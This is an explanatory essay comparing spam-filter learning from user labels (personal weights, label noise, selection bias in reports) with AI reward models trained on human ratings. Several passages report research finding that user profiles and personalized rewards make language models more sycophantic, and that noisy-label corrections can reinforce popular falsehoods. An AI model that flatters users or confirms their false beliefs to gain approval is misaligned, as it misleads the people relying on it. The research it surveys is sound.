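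Storing a separate weight for every combination of word and user would have taken too much memory, since Yahoo's data contained about 40 million different words and 400,000 users, or 16 trillion possible combinations. The researchers instead used a hash function, a formula that assigns each word or word-user combination to one of a fixed number of slots, each with its own weight. Several combinations may share a slot, but most combinations never occur or hardly matter, so about 4 million slots were enough. With far fewer slots, the sharing added so much noise that the most active labelers gained at the expense of people with few labels.

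The researchers used 3.2 million labeled messages from two weeks, training on the first ten days and testing on the last four. They set every filter to misclassify 1 percent of good mail. On average, the combined filter let through about 30 percent less spam than a purely global one. An agreement with Yahoo prevented them from publishing absolute error rates, so we can't tell how many spam messages this spared the average user.

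Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, broke the result down by how many training labels each person had supplied. The heaviest labelers got up to 65 percent less spam. People who had supplied no labels still got almost 20 percent less, although the filter had no data on their preferences.

According to the researchers, this happens because personal weights protect the shared ones from unusual opinions. Suppose one man reports 30 issues of a newsletter as spam, while nine other readers each mark two issues as "good". In a purely global filter, 30 of the 48 labels are "spam", so the filter learns to treat the newsletter as spam. In the combined filter, his reports also raise his personal weights. Once these are high enough to predict his next report, the gap between label and score almost disappears, so further reports hardly change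 the shared weights. The other nine readers then have more influence on the shared weights, and a new subscriber who has never labeled anything gets a filter closer to the majority view.

Weinberger and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and the personal weights may also have absorbed false labels from spammers. But the result is a good reason to keep minority labels, which majority-vote cleaning deletes. If each label is linked to the user who gave it, the filter can use minority labels for those users without letting them distort the results for everyone else.

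### One reward model for everyone

An AI assistant's reward model that learns from everyone's ratings, without data on who gave them, is in much the same position as a global spam filter. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", which includes anything that influences a rating but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions.

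One paper gives the example of a company whose assistant helps students apply to college. Suppose 80 percent of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a U.S. program for low-income students. Most ratings then favor answers that leave it out, and training makes the assistant mention it less. Most customers are slightly better off, but the others may never find out how they could afford college.

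Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons between two answers. In the standard method, the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the reward. This is the same S-shaped formula that turned a spam filter's sum of weights into a score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters have different tastes, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. The proof assumes that there are enough comparisons and that they cover all pairs of answers equally.

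The Borda count is an old voting rule, and it can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters like a short answer best, then a medium one, then a long one. The other 40 percent like the medium answer best, then the long one, then the short one. Each row shows how often an answer wins:

| Answer | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
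| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the medium answer first, although 60 percent of raters prefer the short one. If the developers had left out the long answer, the short one would have come first. So the ranking depends partly on which other answers the raters saw.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. A wealthy student who is mildly bored by the Pell Grant and a poor student who badly needs it count equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to identify the answer with the greatest average benefit. A thumbs-down also looks the same whether the user was irritated or seriously harmed. Giving strong feelings more weight would help the poor student, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

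Their own proposal resembles a graymail detector. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and a wide range suggests that raters disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the whole dataset scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. Scoring each answer by the bottom of the new model's range reduced this to 13 percent, and identified helpful answers almost as well. This makes the assistant more careful about disputed answers, but the assistant still gives everyone the same answer.

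### Reward models that know the user

Personalized reward models predict what a particular user would prefer. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues explain the need for them with a question on which 51 percent of users prefer one answer and 49 percent another. An assistant that always gives the more popular answer leaves 49 percent of users unhappy every time, while one that alternates in proportion to the votes leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

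Their model, developed at Google DeepMind, divides the work much as Yahoo's filter did. From many people's comparisons, it learns a set of features that matter to raters, and everyone shares these. Each user then has a personal weight for every feature, and the reward is the weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

If the features were brevity and formality, one user might have weights of 2 and −1 and another 0 and 3. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, using a small logistic regression. About 30 comparisons were enough in the main experiment. Unlike Yahoo's filter, the model has no shared verdict to fall back on, so it needs a default for users who haven't rated anything.

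Barreto and colleagues mostly tested the model on artificial users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. With only ten comparisons per user, the model predicted new users' choices correctly about 70 percent of the time. Two large language models given the same ten examples in their prompts did no better than chance. In a more realistic test, they used existing reward models in place of users, and the personalized model matched or beat a shared one in most cases. Neither test shows how well the model would work with real people, whose tastes are less tidy and may change.

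Later work suggests that real preferences are hard to predict. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers in which one followed a particular user's requirements and the other violated them. The best model chose correctly 75.94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores and people's ratings of personalized answers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so part of the problem may be that outsiders cannot tell what suits somebody else.

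Most users also give very little feedback, a problem Yahoo had too. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes training a reward model's starting point so that a few examples are enough to adapt it to a new user. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes grouping users with similar preferences. During training, the system compares each reward with earlier rewards from the same group, which is meant to stop the assistant from drifting toward the majority's taste.

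### Personalized flattery

Personalization is riskier for an assistant than for a spam filter. A filter that learns to deliver Viagra advertisements to one user doesn't affect anyone else. But an assistant that learns a user rewards agreement may confirm his false beliefs, and if he rewards help with writing phishing messages, it will harm other people. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that personalized assistants could form "echo chambers" around individual users.

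There is evidence that giving assistants information about a user makes them more agreeable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models with 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Placing a short profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while a profile of a different person made little difference. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. These experiments added information to the prompt and did not train a personalized reward model, so they support the objection only indirectly. A reward model trained on the user's own ratings could have a stronger effect, because it would reward flattery directly.

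Models also differ in how much a profile increases their flattery. If some can use one with almost no increase, personalization does not have to bring flattery with it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that information about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic, and points out that assistants can adapt to people in many ways that don't involve agreeing with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a task calls for factual correction. An assistant could then remember that a user likes short answers without consulting his political views before checking a statistic.

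Using one reward model for everyone would not remove the problem either, because if most raters enjoy flattery, the model will learn to flatter everybody, including the people who dislike it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for such a preference in three large collections of human comparisons. In all three, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, but the difference was often largest where agreeing was appropriate.

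Barreto and colleagues propose a more direct safeguard, adding features for safety and factual accuracy to those the model has learned. This works only if users cannot change the weights on those features. Otherwise, someone who dislikes being corrected could end up with a negative weight on accuracy. Even a fixed weight may not be enough. Suppose the reward function for the man who wanted to deduct his commute is 2 × accuracy + w × agreement. The correct answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for agreement, so its reward is 2. A false but welcome answer scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for agreement, so its reward is w. If his ratings raise w to 3, the false answer gets the higher reward. The developer would also have to keep w below 2, but could safely let him choose the length and formality of his answers.

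## Mistakes and changes of mind

A personal filter or reward model deals with disagreement between people, but it still relies on each person's labels being consistent, and often they aren't. Someone may mark a shop's newsletter "good" in March and report the next issue in April, which leaves the provider with contradictory labels for nearly the same message. She may have made a mistake, such as pressing the wrong button or not recognizing the shop. Her judgment may depend on the situation, such as how busy she is when the newsletter arrives, or her preference may have changed since March.

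If two of a user's labels conflict because one was a slip, the filter should ignore that one. If her judgment varies with the situation, both labels are correct, and the filter needs to learn what they depend on. If she has changed her mind, her old labels were correct when she gave them but are now out of date.

### The subscriber who loses interest

The trouble is that all three cases can begin in the same way. Suppose a subscriber labels six issues of a newsletter. The last two columns show what share of her labels say "spam", first if every label counts equally, then if each label counts half as much as the one after it:

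| What happened | Her labels, oldest first | Equal weights | Recent labels count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pressed the wrong button once | good, good, good, spam, good, good | 17% | 13% |
| She dislikes the newsletter when she is busy | good, good, good, spam, good, spam | 33% | 63% |
| She has lost interest | good, good, good, spam, spam, spam | 50% | 89% |

After four issues the three histories are identical. The spam share is then 25 percent with equal weights and 53 percent with the method that favors recent labels. If the filter blocks the newsletter above 50 percent, the second method blocks it after the first report. The woman who has lost interest wants that, but the other two lose the newsletter because of a slip or a busy day. With equal weights, the filter still hasn't blocked it after three reports in a row. Neither method suits the woman who dislikes the newsletter only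 when she is busy, because the filter has no information about when that is.

The provider may never get the later labels, because the first report can send the next issues to the spam folder. It could ask her, but asking after every report would soon annoy her.

Old labels can also become less useful because spam itself changes. *Personal Email Spam Filtering with Minimal User Interaction* (Mojdeh, 2012) found that good personal filters did poorly when trained on a person's older mail and tested on newer mail. Changes in spam or in people's tastes could explain this, so the result does not show how often people change their minds.

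### SpamOrHam

Slips are easier to study, provided there are correct answers to compare the labels with. Cormack and Lynam's public collection of Enron mail and spam came with carefully checked reference labels. In April 2006 John Graham-Cumming, an independent consultant, opened a website where volunteers could check them again, which he describes in *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). The site picked one of the 92,189 messages at random and showed it both as it would look in Microsoft Outlook and in raw form. The visitor then chose "This is Spam", "This is Ham" (meaning good mail) or "I'm not sure".

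The volunteers cast about 207,000 votes and agreed with the reference label on roughly 92 percent of the 81,013 messages that had votes. On another 1,618 messages, several people had voted and their combined verdict contradicted the reference label. Sometimes the volunteers were right. For example, the collection wrongly listed a message to an alumni mailing list as spam. But they also mistook electronic greeting cards and a US Airways marketing message for spam, and many believed that a fraudulent PayPal message was genuine.

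These volunteers were judging other people's mail, so they probably made some mistakes that the recipient would not have made. But they had come to the site to judge messages and could look at the full headers, which few people do while clearing an inbox. Their error rate is therefore only a rough guide to that of report-spam clicks.

Graham-Cumming's early estimate was that people mislabel up to 2 percent of messages. That seems too low for individual votes, because even the combined verdict was wrong on 1,618 messages, or 2 percent. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives a volunteer error rate of 6.7 percent, compared with less than 0.5 percent for a good filter trained on accurate labels. The comparison favors the filter, because it had learned from thousands of examples how the people who made the reference labels defined spam, while the volunteers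 had to rely on their own definitions.

Paid raters were not reliably more accurate. Sculley and Cormack (2009, *Going Mini*) paid online workers one cent per message to label two other collections. The workers spent about 16 seconds on each message and mislabeled 5 percent of one collection and 16 percent of the other. The workers with the lower error rate had needed a stronger record of approved work to take part, but their messages may also have been easier.

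### Volunteers make the same mistakes

An error rate does not show whether mistakes fall evenly or pile up on certain messages. Cormack and Kołcz published counts that make it possible to check. They took the 80,476 messages that had at least two SpamOrHam votes and picked two votes at random for each:

| Outcome | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First vote contradicts the reference label | 5,535 | 6.9% |
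| Second vote contradicts the reference label | 5,512 | 6.8% |
| The two votes contradict each other | 8,113 | 10.1% |
| Both votes contradict the reference label | 1,467 | 1.8% |

If the mistakes were independent, both votes would be wrong on about 0.5 percent of the messages (6.9 percent of 6.8 percent), or 379 messages. The actual number is almost four times as high. When one volunteer contradicted the reference label, the other also did so 27 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent on all other messages.

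Volunteers also made mistakes more often on good mail than on spam. In the first set of votes, they called 10.5 percent of the good mail spam and 4.2 percent of the spam good. This difference explains a little of the clustering, since two people are more likely to err together on the kind of mail that people misjudge more often. Allowing for it raises the expected number of shared contradictions from 379 to 458, but the actual number, 1,467, is still more than three times as high. Some of these cases must be mistakes in the reference labels, like the alumni message. The rest are messages that mislead people in general, or that fit the volunteers' idea of spam but not the researchers'.

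Kolcz and Cormack (2009), in *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise*, found that labeling errors depend heavily on the genre of mail. They also found that automatic methods that use a filter's confidence to spot suspicious labels tend to pick out messages that people are likely to mislabel. This helps a provider decide which labels to check, but it also means that filters and people have trouble with much the same mail, so a filter's own classification is a poor substitute for checking. Using information about genre improved filtering, and the results beat the best published figures at the time for two standard collections.

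### Random and natural noise

Label noise means labels that differ from the correct answer. The noise is random if errors are spread evenly across all messages, and natural if the errors come from real people and cluster on certain content. At the same error rate, the two kinds can have very different effects.

Suppose a provider has labels for 1,000 good messages, including 100 airline offers, and 60 of the messages are wrongly labeled "spam". If the errors are random, about 6 of them are on airline offers. The filter then has about 94 "good" labels and 6 "spam" labels for the offers, so it delivers them. If all 60 errors are on airline offers, the filter has 40 "good" labels and 60 "spam" labels, so it learns to block them. With ten times as many labels and the same pattern of errors, the counts would be 400 and 600, and the filter would still block the offers.

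Cormack and Mojdeh showed how a filter can learn a pattern of mistakes. They trained personal filters on the verdicts of a commercial desktop filter as well as those of the webmail filter. The desktop filter missed 6.64 percent of the spam. A logistic regression filter trained on its verdicts missed 5.98 percent at the same false-positive rate, so it had mostly learned to repeat the errors. A filter trained on the same verdicts with naive Bayes, a simpler method that counts how often each word or fragment of text appears in spam and in good mail, missed only 0.29 percent. Logistic regression did worse because it is more capable of learning patterns, including the pattern in the desktop filter's mistakes.

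Simple filters also worked well despite human labeling mistakes. In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack built filters that used at most 64 features of a message instead of millions. When trained on labels from volunteers and paid workers, several of these filters did better on two of the three collections than a standard method that used every feature. A filter with so few features has little room to memorize individual wrong labels.

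Most providers would rather repair a strong filter than replace it with a weak one. Sculley and Cormack (2008) tested such repairs in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*. They found that noisy labels harmed or even broke the best filters of the time, including recent winners of the TREC competition. The repairs, as Mojdeh lists them, included changing the weights less after each label, removing or correcting suspicious labels, and using regularization, which keeps a filter from fitting individual examples too closely. These repairs worked against random noise, but natural noise remained "a difficult challenge".

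Cormack himself questioned this last finding a year later. He and Kołcz trained various filters on SpamOrHam votes. One was a support vector machine, which looks for the widest possible gap between spam and good mail. Its error rate against the reference labels was 5.99 percent, but fell to 1.82 percent when they changed one setting to make it fit the training labels less closely. The votes it had learned from were wrong almost four times as often as the adjusted filter. They concluded that filters probably handle natural noise about as well as random noise, and that the best repaired filter had looked mediocre in 2008 largely because of errors in the labels used to test it.

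The improvement from 5.99 to 1.82 percent is good evidence that a filter can average out many individual slips. The claim about natural noise is weaker because it depends on how Cormack and Kołcz define a correct label, which is the one most people would choose if an unlimited number of volunteers voted. By that definition, if most volunteers mistakenly trust the PayPal message, a filter that delivers it is right. This may be reasonable for greeting cards, but not for fraud. Cormack and Kołcz also tested the filters against the filters' own combined verdict, which they acknowledge could reflect "group think".

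### Testing with wrong labels

Wrong labels also make it hard to tell how good a filter is. Suppose 600 labels in a test collection of 10,000 messages are wrong, and a filter misclassifies only 50 messages. Its true error rate is 0.5 percent. If all 50 errors are on correctly labeled messages, the filter's output differs from the label on those 50 and on the 600 wrongly labeled messages, so its apparent error rate is 6.5 percent. If all 50 errors are on wrongly labeled messages, its output matches the label on those 50 and differs on the other 550, so the apparent rate is 5.5 percent.

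Cormack and Kołcz point out that a filter with a true error rate of 1 percent could have a measured error rate anywhere from 5 to 7 percent. It might therefore look better than a filter that makes half as many errors, but only if it makes the same mistakes as the people who labeled the test messages. This is most likely when the noise is natural and the filter has learned from similar people.

In their own experiment, they ranked 17 filters once by the reference labels and once by SpamOrHam votes, and found no statistically significant reversals. But the votes made the filters look much more alike. Two filters with error rates of 1.82 and 2.49 percent by the reference labels had rates of 6.76 and 7.09 percent by the votes. An engineer with only the votes might decide that the better filter was not worth the trouble, even though the other made over a third more errors by the reference labels.

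To compare two filters, it helps to look only at the messages on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 300 messages, and filter A is correct on 200 of them and filter B on the other 100. A reviewer who is correct 90 percent of the time will side with A on about 190 messages and with B on about 110, which still identifies the better filter. The reviewer only has to do better than chance, as long as the mistakes don't favor one of the filters. This method ranks the filters but cannot give their true error rates.

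Mislabeling also occurs outside email. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* examined naturally occurring label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio, and warned that these errors could mislead people about which models work best.

### Asking raters twice

People who rate assistants contradict themselves too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

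A short calculation shows how much noise this could mean. Suppose each person has a fixed preference and reports the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. The two reports match if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of a match is

(1 − e)² + e²

This equals 0.68 when e is 0.2, so one judgment in five would be wrong. For the "slightly better" pairs, e would be about 0.29. These figures are rough because the sample was small and some people may have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice. The calculation also assumes that every contradiction is a slip.

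People sometimes contradict an earlier preference for a good reason. The same paper gives the example of a user who once asked for explanations suited to his profession and now wants a general overview. He has not changed his mind about the earlier request, but it does not apply to this one. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how assistants use remembered preferences, two people read 400 written situations and judged both whether a stored preference still held and whether it was relevant to the new request. They considered every preference still valid, and agreed about relevance in 99 percent of cases. The distinction is evidently clear when someone has written the situation to illustrate it, but a thumbs-down comes with no such description.

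The consistency of ratings also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two answers were. Two raters were within one point 84 percent of the time when they judged form, and 78 percent when they judged overall similarity. Individual raters were usually consistent when they saw the same pair again. However, one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, and the raters were judging similarity rather than choosing the answer they preferred.

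### People without an opinion

A rater may also have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a person who had rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, three times on a 100-point scale, giving it 10, 50 and 100. This person's view of the greeting probably hadn't changed that much. More likely, they entered arbitrary numbers because the form required a rating.

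The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by the likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | The greeting |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| A fault in the rating process, such as careless reading | 4 | An answer that only repeated the question, rated 47 and 1 |
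| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

An opinion formed on the spot varies with context. The neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater thinks of first. The table includes only large contradictions, so it does not show how common each cause is among ratings in general. The researchers also inferred the causes from the content without asking the raters.

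A second dataset, in which people rated how harmful various requests were, suggests that the errors are not random. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. Overall, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of the requests.

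This shows that the choice of raters matters, but it does not prove that inconsistent people are too lenient. Someone who gives every alarming request close to 100 points has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look reliable only because their scores are near the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

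### What noise-tolerant training assumes

Developers can try to correct for wrong ratings during training. One method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. Training tries to reduce a penalty, called the loss, which is small when the assistant already favors the answer that the rater chose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a version called robust DPO, which assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being the wrong way round. If A is the loss for the label as given and B the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

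((1 − ε) × A − ε × B) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.2, and the loss for a comparison is 0.2 with the correct label and 1.7 with the wrong one. The corrected loss is then −0.3 for a correct label and 2.2 for a wrong one. With eight correct labels and two wrong ones, the average is 0.2, the same as ten correct labels would give without the correction. If ε is 0.5, the labels are wrong half the time and contain no information, so the formula divides by zero. According to the guide, values between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real data.

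The correction works if the errors are random, but it can make matters worse if many raters make the same mistake. Suppose 65 percent of raters prefer an answer telling an American that he can deduct the cost of driving to work, which is false. With ε at 0.2, the method assumes that random flips have shrunk the majority. It estimates the true share as (0.65 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4), or 75 percent, and trains the assistant to favor the false answer more strongly than the raw ratings would.

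Uneven errors are sometimes less harmful. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests training with labels that are more likely to be wrong when two answers are almost equally good, and describes this as more realistic than a fixed error rate. The repeated comparisons of ChatGPT answers fit this pattern, since people were least consistent when their preferences were slight. These errors do limited damage because it matters little which of two nearly equal answers wins. The false tax answer is a different problem because most of the raters are wrong in the same direction.

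*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a single error rate. Its method estimates the probability of error for each comparison from the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is to the model, and how clearly the model favors one over the other. When the estimate exceeds 50 percent, training can treat the label as reversed. This could correct the label of a rater who lost track while comparing two long answers. But none of the three features shows whether a tax answer is true, and a model that has already learned the popular mistake may treat a correct label as the error. The method also assumes that raters have a true preference that something then distorts, which does not describe the person who rated the greeting.

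Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters a few items twice, which would at least reveal how noisy the ratings are. This is practical with paid raters, but users of an assistant seldom rate the same answer twice. Repetition also would not expose a mistake that someone makes consistently.

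## Few people click, and only on what they see

Even accurate labels can mislead a provider if they come from a small group of people or cover an unusual part of the mail. Report-spam clicks have both problems. Most people never bother to label a message, while a few label a great many. And people can report only the messages that the filter lets through to the inbox.

### The many who never label

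A spam filter is meant to save people work, and Sculley (2007) remarked in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering* that requiring them to judge every message "defeats the purpose of the filter". At Yahoo, many users gave no labels. Attenberg and colleagues found that the number of labels per user roughly followed a power law, in which small numbers are very common and large ones are rare but still matter.

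Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people label one message each, and that the number of people falls with the square of the number of labels each person gives. Then 250 people label two messages, 10 people label ten, and one person labels 31. About 5 percent of people label ten or more messages, but they supply 30 percent of the labels. Yahoo's users may have been more or less uneven than this, but in any such pattern a provider learns mostly about the tastes of the people who click most.

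### Silence is not approval

Google's engineers realized that a provider cannot count every unreported message as good. If a spam campaign reaches 1,000 inboxes and 200 people report it, counting the rest as good would produce 200 correct "spam" labels and 800 false "good" ones. A filter trained on these labels would give the next copy a spam score of about 0.2 and deliver it.

Ignoring the silent recipients causes the opposite mistake. Microsoft's *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent that describes the method behind the Hotmail panel, gives the example of the New York Times, which regularly sends legitimate mail but gets complaints from a few subscribers who forget they signed up. A filter that learns only from complaints has no evidence that most readers want the mail, and may block it for everyone.

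Comparing report rates helps in clear cases, since far more than a few forgetful subscribers will report a real spam campaign. But a report rate combines two quantities:

report rate = share of recipients who consider the message spam × share of those who report it

A report rate of 2 percent could mean that 4 percent of recipients object to a message and half of them report it. It could also mean that 40 percent object and one in twenty of them reports it.

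### Estimating a person's spam from a few reports

Chang and colleagues ran into this problem with their personal thresholds. For people outside the Hotmail panel, they had to use the filter's verdicts and each person's reports to estimate the number of spam messages.

As before, n is the number of messages sent to the person and P the share of spam in everyone's mail. Let r be the number of messages the person reported and c the number of spam messages the filter caught, which the researchers estimated by multiplying the number it diverted by the share of its "spam" verdicts that are usually right. The first estimator assumes that the person reported all the spam that reached the inbox:

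P_u = (c + r + P) / (n + 1)

The second adds an estimate, m, of the spam that the person saw and did not report:

m = P × (n − c − r)

P_u = (c + r + m + P) / (n + 1)

For example, a woman might receive 100 messages when half of all mail is spam. The filter diverts 40 of them, and 90 percent of the messages it diverts are spam, so c is 36. She reports 4 more. The first estimator puts her spam rate at 40 percent. The second also counts half of the remaining 60 messages as spam, which gives 70 percent. That is probably too high, because the filter has already removed much of the spam, so the remaining messages should contain less of it than average.

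To test the estimators, Chang and colleagues took panel data, hid the labels of half the users and simulated their reports. Each spam message that the filter missed had a fixed chance of being reported. When that chance was 20 percent, the first estimator raised the share of spam caught from 37 to 43 percent, at a false-positive rate of 10 percent, and the second did about as well. The second was better than the first when reports were rare and worse when they were common, as expected if it overcounts unreported spam. The six-point gain is roughly a quarter of the gain from complete labels in the researchers' other test.

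Real reports would probably help less than the simulated ones, because the simulated users were all equally willing to click and never reported good mail. If two real people dislike the same newsletters but only one uses the button, both estimators will rate the one who doesn't as more tolerant.

### The blind spot in Gmail's complaint rate

Selection affects even the complaint rate that Google shows senders, because the rate counts only messages that reached engaged recipients' inboxes. Google warns that the rate may look low when Gmail automatically sends many of a sender's messages to spam, because fewer reach an inbox where someone could report them. A high rate can suddenly drop to 0 for the same reason.

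Imagine a company that sends 10,000 messages, of which recipients would report 200 if all of them arrived:

| What Gmail does | Messages in inboxes | Reports | Visible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers everything | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Diverts 9,000, including 195 that people would report | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Diverts 9,000 at random | 1,000 | about 20 | about 2% |

The visible rate falls to a quarter of its former level, although the company has changed nothing. It falls because the filter is good at picking out the messages that people would report. Diverting mail at random, even a lot of it, would not lower the rate, because it would remove those messages and others in the same proportion.

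Messages that people rescue from the spam folder count as delivered to the inbox. If 250 recipients press "Not spam", a complaint rate of 5 in 1,000 falls to 5 in 1,250, or 0.4 percent. A sender who sees the rate improve cannot tell whether people like the mail better or have stopped getting it in their inboxes. Google lists a low complaint rate with a poor reputation as a known situation, and says one possible cause is that mail is being automatically diverted to spam.

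A provider that trains on reports has the same problem. Recent reports would make the company's mail look much less objectionable than before. If the provider retrained its filter on those reports alone, the filter might let the mail back into the inbox, and the complaints would return.

### The Hotmail panel

To correct for this, Microsoft asked more than 200,000 Hotmail volunteers a day about messages they might otherwise never have seen. The system picked incoming messages at random, including ones the filter was going to put in the junk folder or delete. It sent the recipient a special copy of each message and asked them to label it "good" or "spam". No volunteer got more than one request a day.

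The panel gave explicit "good" labels and also labeled mail the filter would have hidden. Its labels let Microsoft estimate how much incoming mail people considered spam, which report-spam clicks cannot do. In April and May 2007, the panel labeled 58.1 percent of its messages "spam".

The sample still had biases. Volunteers may care more about spam than others, or judge it more carefully. The daily limit also gave too little weight to people who get a lot of mail, because one request covers a fifth of the day's mail for someone who receives 5 messages but only a hundredth for someone who receives 100. Microsoft could correct for that because it knows how much mail each person gets.

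Hotmail deleted mail from known spammers on its block lists before the sampling began, so the panel could not correct for its absence. According to Chang and colleagues, internal studies found the panel's mail a reasonable approximation of what Hotmail users received. But the panel could not reveal whether the block lists had deleted mail that people wanted.

Microsoft's patent suggests using ordinary reports alongside the panel, after reweighting the reports to account for mail that nobody had a chance to report. If the filter lets through one in ten copies of some kind of spam, and one in five recipients reports it, then each report represents about 50 copies. This works only if some copies get through, because there are no reports to weight when the filter catches every copy.

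Random messages are right for measuring a filter but not the most efficient for training it, because a filter learns little from another obvious pill advertisement. Sculley tested filters that select which messages need labels, and they outperformed random selection on two large collections. In one method, the probability of requesting a label is b / (b + d), where d is the message's distance from the boundary between spam and good mail, and b is a setting. With b at 0.1, the filter requests a label for every message on the boundary and for one in ten messages at a distance of 0.9.

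A simpler version collects labels only for messages within a fixed distance of the border. It worked well in the tests because these filters tended to give uncertain scores before they made confident mistakes. But Sculley warned that a filter with a bad start could remain "never in doubt, but never correct", because it would never collect labels for its worst mistakes.

### Who rates an assistant, and what

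Ratings of AI assistants are also sparse. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 randomly chosen regular users sent it about 36,000 messages. They gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 answers, or 0.6 percent. Only 2 percent of the conversations included a rating.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports that users gave a Love reaction, a heart, to about 0.1 percent of the Meta AI chatbot's answers. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. A developer who learns from hearts will therefore get little feedback on answers to, say, tax questions.

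A few people also do much of the rating. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) describes a tool that comments on English learners' essays. The students rated about 3 percent of the comments they viewed, and 92 percent of the ratings were likes. Of the 259 students who rated anything, 188 gave only one rating. Ten heavy users gave a median of 18.5 ratings each, and together they probably gave about a third of all ratings.

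Poor design may be part of the reason so few people give feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback and found that the controls were often hard to find and the wording unclear. Better controls would bring in more ratings, but not necessarily from a more representative group of users.

That matters because the share of thumbs-up is easy to mistake for the share of satisfied users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7 percent of ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73.4 percent in November, but cautions that the people who rate are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may differ from typical use. If 75 percent of ratings are thumbs-up, and satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, then 75 percent of users are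 satisfied. The true share is 86 percent if dissatisfied users are twice as likely to click, and 60 percent if satisfied users are twice as likely. Collecting more ratings would not narrow that range.

### Silence after an answer

Like mail providers, developers must decide what to infer when users don't click. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million answers, labeling each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. They raised the share of answers with hearts to 10 percent to give the model enough examples to learn from, but the other 900,000 answers still got a 0 whether users had disliked them or just moved on.

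These labels are correct for a model that only has to predict hearts, but misleading when a developer treats the prediction as a measure of what users want. Han and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart in response to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate reward model for safety to offset the problem.

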